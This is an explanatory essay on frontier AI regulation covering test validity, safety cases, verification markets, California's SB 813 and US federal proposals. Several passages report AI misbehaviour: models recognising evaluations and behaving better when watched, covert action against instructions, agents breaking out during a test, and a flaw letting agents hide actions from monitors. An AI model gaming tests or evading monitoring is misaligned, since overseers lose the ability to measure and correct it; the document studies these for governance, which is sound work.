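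AISI's method can't find every kind of failure either. It started from past incidents, and AISI says it is an urgent and open problem to find failures that no earlier model has shown. Incident reports, by contrast, can reveal new kinds of failure but not how common they are. OpenAI said this about six cases it published in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

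### Products that recognise the test

About 11 million cars worldwide had Volkswagen software that cut emissions only during official tests. The software detected the tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running.

Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for over a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation. The European Union has since added road tests to its laboratory tests.

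AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning showed it thought it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. The researchers also trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, which reduced the rate of this behaviour in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the models behaved better when their reasoning mentioned a test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

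A simple model shows how much this could matter. If a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those, then

observed failure rate = (1 − *a*) × true failure rate.

If a model recognises 20.6% of tests as tests and never fails those, the results understate its true failure rate by about a fifth, which a regulator could correct for. If it recognises 99% of them, a model that fails once in 100 real tasks appears to fail once in 10,000. Nobody knows the exact share, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

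Testers can copy the road tests by using realistic tasks or by monitoring models at work. This is harder than it was for cars, since a model can notice small oddities in a simulation. Cheating is also harder to prove afterwards, because there may be no separate test-recognising software to find and no engineer who wrote it. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell evasion from improvement, and ordinary tests before release don't provide that access.

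### Results that appear years later

New Zealand had a different problem with its building code, which replaced detailed instructions with required results in the early 1990s. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and a building's structure generally had to last at least 50 years. Builders could choose how to meet these requirements. Many used smooth cladding without a drainage gap and, from the late 1990s, untreated pine frames. Water got in behind the cladding and the frames rotted. In 2009, the accounting firm PwC estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

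The code stated the outcome reasonably clearly, but nobody could observe it when a building was approved. Inspectors had to judge from drawings and a few visits whether a wall would stay dry for decades. By the time the rot appeared, many of the companies responsible had closed. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May blames much of the failure on weak accountability, not just on the decision to specify outcomes. The government later returned partly to specifying methods. From 2004, its approved designs called for treated timber and, behind riskier cladding, a gap for water to drain.

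Harm from AI can also take years to appear. If a model writes software with a subtle security flaw, the software may work for years before an attacker finds the flaw. A model used by thousands of companies could repeat the same mistake in all their software, much as builders across New Zealand used the same materials. For such harms, a regulator can require both the outcome and methods known to help, such as independent review of important code.

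### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. Aviation and nuclear power already use these structured arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) recommends them for both company self-regulation and government regulation. The developer starts with a claim, such as that no agent will escape its test environment, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support.

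This can greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose an escape does harm only if the agent tries to get out, its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it runs) fails to hold it, and the monitors miss the escape. If each of these has at most a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all three is at most one in a million. The developer needs about 300 clean tests for each claim, or 900 in total, instead of three million.

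The calculation works only if the three failures are independent. If one in ten agents that try to escape can defeat both the sandbox and the monitors, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000. This is a realistic worry because a model skilled enough to escape a sandbox may also know how to hide its actions. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

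*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument, each of which relies on different evidence.

| Argument | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause a catastrophe | Capability tests | Tests may miss what the model can do |
| Controls would prevent a catastrophe | Attacks on the sandbox and monitoring | One flaw may defeat several controls |
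| The model is trustworthy | Tests of its behaviour | The model may recognise the tests |
| Trustworthy AI advisers judge the model safe | Their record and reliability | The advisers may share its faults |

The first argument gets weaker as models improve. The conclusion then depends more on the other arguments, whose evidence is harder to check.

A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A reviewer therefore has to look for evidence against the claims in a safety case, not just check that each one has evidence attached.

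On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a long-term goal and says that making them as rigorous as in aviation will be difficult. The proposal would require safety documentation earlier than usual. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, but the Hugging Face break-in happened before deployment.

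The guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard during training. To make the model behave better, developers would remove tasks that reward cheating and stop automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, so it doesn't learn to hide its intentions. To contain the model, they would repeatedly attack their own sandboxes. To monitor it, they would use live systems that can stop a run automatically. Developers would also track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

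Several senior managers, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A veto is useful, but all these people work for the company that wants to train the model. Managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which would give them a reason to take it seriously and perhaps also to make it look good.

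The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that fully implementing the proposals would be far better than current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Attempts are more common than successful escapes, so counting them would provide more data for the statistics.

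In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It also said it couldn't yet fully rely on its models' alignment to prevent harm, so it trained frontier models without live internet access and relied heavily on isolation. In the table's terms, its case for training depends more on controls than on trust.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want mathematical proof instead of test results. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, describe systems with three parts:

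- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which says in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't

A proof covers every situation in the world model, including any that nobody thought to test. It also applies whether or not the AI recognises that it is being tested. An outsider can check the proof without trusting the developer or understanding how the AI works internally.

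The proof does not cover dangers that the world model leaves out. Suppose a verifier shows that the chance of harm within the world model is at most *ε*, and there is a chance *δ* that the world model or specification is wrong in a way that matters. The real chance of harm could then be as high as about *ε* + *δ*. If *ε* is one in a billion and *δ* is 1%, almost all the remaining risk comes from possible errors in the world model or specification.

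Software can be proved to meet its specification and still be open to attack. Researchers spent about 20 person-years proving that seL4, the core of an operating system with under 10,000 lines of code, met its specification. The proof relied on assumptions about the processor. In 2018, other researchers revealed Spectre, an attack that steals secrets through tiny differences in a processor's timing. seL4's proof didn't cover those differences, so it couldn't rule out such attacks even though its mathematics was correct.

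The method is most promising where people already have a good world model. Engineers understand the physics of a power grid well enough to specify safe voltages and model how a controller would affect them. A powerful AI could design the controller, and a verifier could reject any design it couldn't prove safe. But proving that the biorisk outcome is met would require a mathematical account of what a terrorist group knows, what it could learn from any possible conversation and what it might then do in a laboratory. Nobody is close to having one. Proofs could still support part of a safety case for a chatbot, for example by showing that its sandbox blocks certain connections.

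### Does the missing science favour conditions?

Hadfield argues that AI regulation has a "technical deficit". A drug company can use established science to decide which risks to investigate and how to run a clinical trial. AI has no comparable science for evaluating a system's risks or reliably reducing them. Tests in which people try to make a model misbehave are mostly improvised, and they change as models do. She thinks this is why governments haven't specified how to run such tests or what result would be acceptable.

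The evidence from 2026 largely supports her. METR's estimates of one model's time horizon differed more than twentyfold, and two careful tests gave conflicting results on which of two models was more likely to exceed its permissions. Better science wouldn't remove all the uncertainty, though. A drug trial with 3,000 patients and no cases of a particular side effect can't rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, so regulators keep watching for harm after they approve the drug.

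A government that sets conditions instead of outcomes still has to measure safety to find out whether a compute threshold or a disclosure duty makes anyone safer. An inspector can count chips or check that a report arrived on time, but that shows only that companies have complied. Hadfield finds the same deficit in rules that require companies to manage risk and in rules that require results.

However, the missing science is a less immediate problem for conditions. A government can enforce a chip limit for years without knowing how much good it does, but it can't enforce a limit on break-ins until it can detect them. Judging whether a condition works may also require less precise measurement. A regulator can learn whether mandatory monitoring reduces break-ins by comparing the number of break-ins at many companies, or at the same companies before and after the rule, without having to judge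 each model.

That comparison works only for harms that happen often enough to count. A government can't judge a condition or a model by waiting to see whether an engineered pandemic happens. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the condition reduces how much models help novices in uplift studies. It would need the same studies to enforce the biorisk outcome directly, so choosing a condition doesn't remove the need to improve them.

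## Private verifiers and government approval

Hadfield doesn't expect governments to develop the missing science, because the companies that make frontier models hold most of the knowledge about them. She also doesn't want those companies to decide how much risk the public bears. She and Jack Clark propose creating an industry whose business is checking AI systems, and having the government regulate it.

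### How a regulatory market works

*Regulatory Markets* calls the new companies private regulators, while later proposals call similar bodies verifiers. The scheme has six steps:

1. The government states the outcomes it wants. Some are numbers, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars below that of human drivers. Others are principles, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
2. Verifiers apply for licences and have to show that their methods achieve these outcomes. The government licenses several of them.
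3. Every developer that the law covers must choose a verifier and pay for its services. It can switch to another one later.
4. The verifier turns the outcomes into technical and organisational requirements and checks that its clients meet them.
5. A developer in good standing with its verifier is in good standing with the government. A developer without a verifier faces penalties.
6. The government keeps auditing the verifiers, and any verifier whose methods don't achieve the outcomes can lose its licence.

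In a regulatory market, the outcome binds the verifier, while the developer mostly faces conditions. Suppose a verifier licensed for the biorisk outcome requires its clients to filter their training data, vet customers who want laboratory advice, and pass an uplift study. One developer does all of this, but a government study later finds that its model still raises a terrorist group's chance of success. The developer remains in good standing because it met its verifier's requirements, but the verifier may lose its licence. If the outcome rule applied to developers, this developer would have broken the law.

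One advantage is that a verifier can spread the cost of inventing a better test over several clients. It also has a reason to invent one, because developers will prefer a verifier whose checks are cheap and quick. Hadfield expects some of these inventions to be AI systems that monitor other AI systems. A verifier could also work in many countries, with a licence from each government.

The drawback is that a developer has less reason to look for dangers its verifier has missed. A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report any such danger they find and leaving them liable for the harm.

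The closest existing arrangement is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its rules. But FINRA has no competitors, although the 1938 law behind it allowed for several such bodies. The SEC also doesn't judge it by outcomes. FINRA's record therefore provides little evidence about competition between private regulators or government oversight based on outcomes, the two features that make a regulatory market new.

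### Can the government check the verifiers?

Hadfield thinks a government would find verifiers easier to regulate than developers. It can judge results without knowing the best way to achieve them, and it can require verifiers to provide data as a condition of their licences. Verifiers would also have a reason to expose rivals that misled the government. She adds that there would probably be fewer verifiers than companies to check. This is plausible for hiring software, which thousands of employers use, but not for frontier AI. If there were five developers and three verifiers, the government would save little work.

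The government would still have to measure the outcome. Suppose a verifier approves 30 models and updates in a year, and three of them breach the biorisk limit. If the government retests five at random with a perfect test, it has a 43% chance of finding at least one of the three. Retesting ten raises the chance to 72%. No perfect test exists, however, and spot checks need the same science as testing every model, though they take less work.

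### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, wants verifiers to be optional for developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license several verifiers, each of which would publish safety standards and audit its clients once a year. A developer that met the standards would be protected from tort lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models, but would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

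Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which don't have to compensate people defrauded by callers. But he wouldn't protect developers from lawsuits over their own use of a model. Certification wouldn't have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit by Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in were part of OpenAI's own test.

He also borrows Hayek's distinction between structures organised around processes and structures organised around goals, and prefers those organised around processes. His verifiers would certify that a developer takes more care than usual, not that it achieves a particular result. The scheme would consist mostly of conditions at first, though lawmakers could later judge verifiers by a number, such as how many incidents their clients' models cause.

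A voluntary scheme can't require precautions that cost a developer much more than the scheme's benefits are worth to it. In the earlier epidemic example, where only one lawsuit in ten would succeed, the developer's expected damages are $50 million, so protection from those lawsuits is worth about that much. A verifier that insisted on a $2 billion precaution would probably lose the client. Certification has other benefits, including protection from smaller lawsuits and, as Ball expects, a better reputation with corporate customers. Even so, the scheme seems better suited to preventing ordinary misuse than to preventing catastrophes.

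### What California enacted

California first considered a design close to Ball's. An early version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later version, lists Fathom as the bill's source. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal.

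The legislature removed both the certification and the presumption before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". The agency has to consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods
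- has staff with enough technical expertise
- manages its conflicts of interest
- is independent of the companies it assesses

A verifier may charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on what it finds. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

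No developer has to hire a verifier. If someone sues a developer, the court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

The law also lists factors for the agency to consider before it suspends a verifier, including false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity and failure to follow appropriate standards. All of these concern the verifier's conduct. A verifier that followed proper methods could keep its designation even if a model it approved later helped a terrorist. SB 813 therefore sets conditions for verifiers without specifying an outcome for anyone.

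AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, also sets conditions. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

BSA, a software industry group, argued that lawmakers should find out where independent verification is needed before they write rules for the organisations that do it. It also worried that the state would favour particular methods before the science was ready. These concerns are reasonable, given how much the field's tests disagreed in 2026. But somebody has to decide which auditors are competent before audits become compulsory, as they will in Illinois in 2028.

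### Who pays the verifier

In all these schemes, the companies being checked can pay their verifiers. Credit-rating agencies have worked this way since the 1970s. A bank that created a mortgage security paid an agency to rate it, and could go to another agency if it expected a low rating. The United States government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

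California's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result wouldn't have solved this problem, because an auditor that receives the same fee whatever it finds still wants the client to hire it again next year.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a stronger remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

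ARI proposes similar safeguards for AI. Developers would pay into a regulator-run fund that pays the verifiers. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, developers would have to change verifiers periodically, and the law would limit staff moves between verifiers and developers. The revenue limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because a verifier with only two frontier clients would get about half of its revenue from each, unless it also checked other kinds of company.

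The Gujarat experiment supports paying verifiers from a fund and assigning them at random, but its auditors measured smoke and waste water, so a second team could check their readings. Repeating an uplift study would take months and might give a different result even if both verifiers were honest.

### Competition and the threat of losing a licence

Competition can make verifiers more lenient as well as more inventive. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

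Hadfield replies that a verifier can't gain much from leniency if it loses its whole business when the government finds out. This deterrent works only if the government is likely enough to find out and act. If leniency brings a verifier an extra $10 million a year and its licence is worth $100 million, leniency pays unless the verifier has more than a 10% chance each year of losing the licence. With the five spot checks described above, the government would find a bad approval 43% of the time, so it would have to revoke the licence in about one in four of those cases. If the government noticed mistakes only after a catastrophe, and a lenient verifier caused one every hundred years on average, the chance of losing the licence would be at most about 1% a year, which is far too low to deter leniency.

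Governments can also be reluctant to carry out such threats. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its indictment over the Enron scandal, leaving only four firms able to audit the largest companies. Three years later, prosecutors let one of the four, KPMG, avoid a trial over illegal tax shelters in return for $456 million and other concessions. Many observers thought prosecutors feared reducing the number to three. Hadfield relies on several verifiers so that the government can close one and still have others, but a market with only a few frontier developers may not support several.

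Ball would make the threat stronger by punishing the verifier's clients too. If a verifier lost its licence, every developer it had certified would lose legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid verifiers known for leniency. But revoking one licence would also expose several large companies to lawsuits, so the commission might hesitate even longer.

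### Can anyone prove that a verifier has failed?

A verifier that is about to lose its licence will probably go to court, where a vague outcome gives it a good defence. *Regulatory Markets* calls for "high confidence" that frontier models don't "significantly" increase the risk of bioterrorism. Suppose the government runs an uplift study with 40 novices in each group. Four succeed at a laboratory task with only the internet, and eight succeed with the model. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the study neither proves that the model helps nor provides high confidence that it is harmless.

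The verifier then keeps its licence if the government has to prove that the verifier missed the outcome, but loses it if the verifier has to show that its methods achieve the outcome. Hadfield puts the burden of proof on verifiers, which would have to keep demonstrating that their methods work. For this to be fair, the law would have to specify the baseline, the margin, the kind of attacker and the acceptable tests. The government would therefore still have to do most of the difficult work of specifying an outcome.

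ARI is more cautious about delegation. It would have the government alone examine every developer at first, because no mature market in verification exists. Once the government certified that verifiers had enough capacity, each developer would also hire one. In a final phase, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review. Government staff would always conduct some examinations themselves, to keep the skills they need to check a verifier's work. Only the government could decide whether a developer's safety standards were good enough.

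| | Regulatory market | Ball's proposal | California | ARI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use a verifier? | Yes | No | No | Only in the later phases |
| What does a developer gain? | Good standing with the government | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | Evidence that a court may consider | No legal protection |
| Why would a verifier lose its status? | It misses the outcomes | It is negligent | It behaves improperly or incompetently | The regulator finds its work poor or dishonest |

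### What approval before release requires

A government could also itself judge each model and forbid its release until it passes. The usual comparison is with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation and define it as a system in which companies must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether they may go ahead. Biden's executive order wasn't approval regulation, because it required developers to report test results but gave officials no veto.

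The tests and the veto strengthen each other. Because the regulator can refuse permission, companies test more carefully and the regulator can insist on good tests. A drug company also has an incentive to behave well after one approval, because most of its future profit depends on products it has yet to submit. A frontier AI developer that releases a new model every few months would have the same incentive.

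Drug approval works because of several conditions that frontier AI meets only partly.

| What the regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A molecule stays the same | Developers update models, and customers add tools to them |
| A way to measure risk | Doctors know the main side effects, and trials can count them | Catastrophic risks have no established indicators |
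| A view of companies' conduct | Companies have to register drugs before testing them on people | Developers run many tests in private |
| A way to enforce the rules | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell through doctors and insurers | Small laboratories, foreign developers and downloaded models may escape |

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and measuring risk the greatest obstacles. Researchers have studied for decades how medicines damage the liver, so a regulator knows to look for this damage and can estimate its frequency. Tests of AI models mostly cover dangers that somebody has already imagined. Regulators made the same mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

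Observing conduct takes many people. American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of figures every quarter. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies it requires after approval. For new drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments after five years.

Some of these conditions have improved since 2024. The disclosure laws of California and Europe give officials a better view of developers' conduct, and training a frontier model still takes a data centre large enough for them to find. But unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, a model can do harm before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Approval might therefore have to begin before a large training run, when the regulator would have even less evidence.

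The FDA's history suggests that a government can start regulating before it has full approval powers or mature testing methods. A 1906 law let officials remove dangerous medicines from the market but did not let them block most new ones beforehand. Companies did not need approval to sell a new drug until the 1930s, and did not have to prove that it worked until 1962. Statistics and clinical trials developed alongside the law. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could grow in a similar way, though they warn that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough.

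Drug regulation is a counterexample to the fear that countries will compete to have the weakest rules. European countries used to approve drugs on less evidence than the United States, but they later raised their standards. The comparison is only mildly reassuring for AI, because a drug approved too easily in one country mostly harms patients there, while a dangerous model can harm people anywhere.

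### The restrictions of June 2026

The US government has already held back frontier models without a law requiring its approval. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's very capable Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

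The legal basis for the restrictions is unclear. Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to seek approval, and ARI doesn't name another law that would authorise the restrictions. OpenAI could in principle have refused a request, whereas an order to Anthropic would have needed legal authority. But a company that depends on the government for contracts, export licences and power for its data centres may not feel free to refuse either one.

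The criterion for approval is also unclear. ARI later wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for a federal law, so it has a reason to stress how disordered the current system is. If its description is right, though, developers couldn't know what would make a model acceptable, and outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had treated two companies alike. The government could block releases, but it had not published the tests that approval regulation also needs.

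The public got access to GPT-5.6 after a delay, but that doesn't show whether the delay made anyone safer. Officials may have used the time to find and fix a serious danger, or may have changed nothing.

Quick action can be justified when a new model might do great harm, and a full approval process would often be too slow. ARI proposes a narrower emergency power that would let named senior officials halt the development or use of a model at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. This test would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it might also block action against dangers that experts suspect and can't yet demonstrate.

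### The White House Accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). All three are conditions. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

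The accord resembles a regulatory market without the public part. The companies get auditors, but the three commitments don't include an outcome for the auditors to check or a licence they could lose.

Congress has considered stronger measures. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of the largest models take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. Those that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill requires the tests but sets no pass mark, so it too imposes a condition. In summer 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee was planning to consider frontier AI legislation, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for a federal law. ARI complained that none of the proposals at the time required a developer's safety practices to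 be adequate for the risks. At the end of November, Congress had not passed a law, and Amodei was still proposing principles for one.

| Proposal | Conditions | Specified outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None among these commitments |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing before deployment | None |
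| Amodei's principles | A waiting period before using a much more capable model in AI research | Safety and security must improve enough to match stated capabilities |
| ARI's proposal | Safety frameworks, examinations and quarterly reports on automated AI research | Minimum safety standards, partly based on how models behave in tests |

ARI's plan would apply to developers that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to cover five kinds of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, and state which test results would make them stop. The regulator would decide whether those limits were strict enough. Congress would require adequate safety without saying how much risk is acceptable, so the regulator would have to choose the figure. In each review, the regulator could raise the required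 level of safety but never lower it, even if the first level proved much stricter than necessary.
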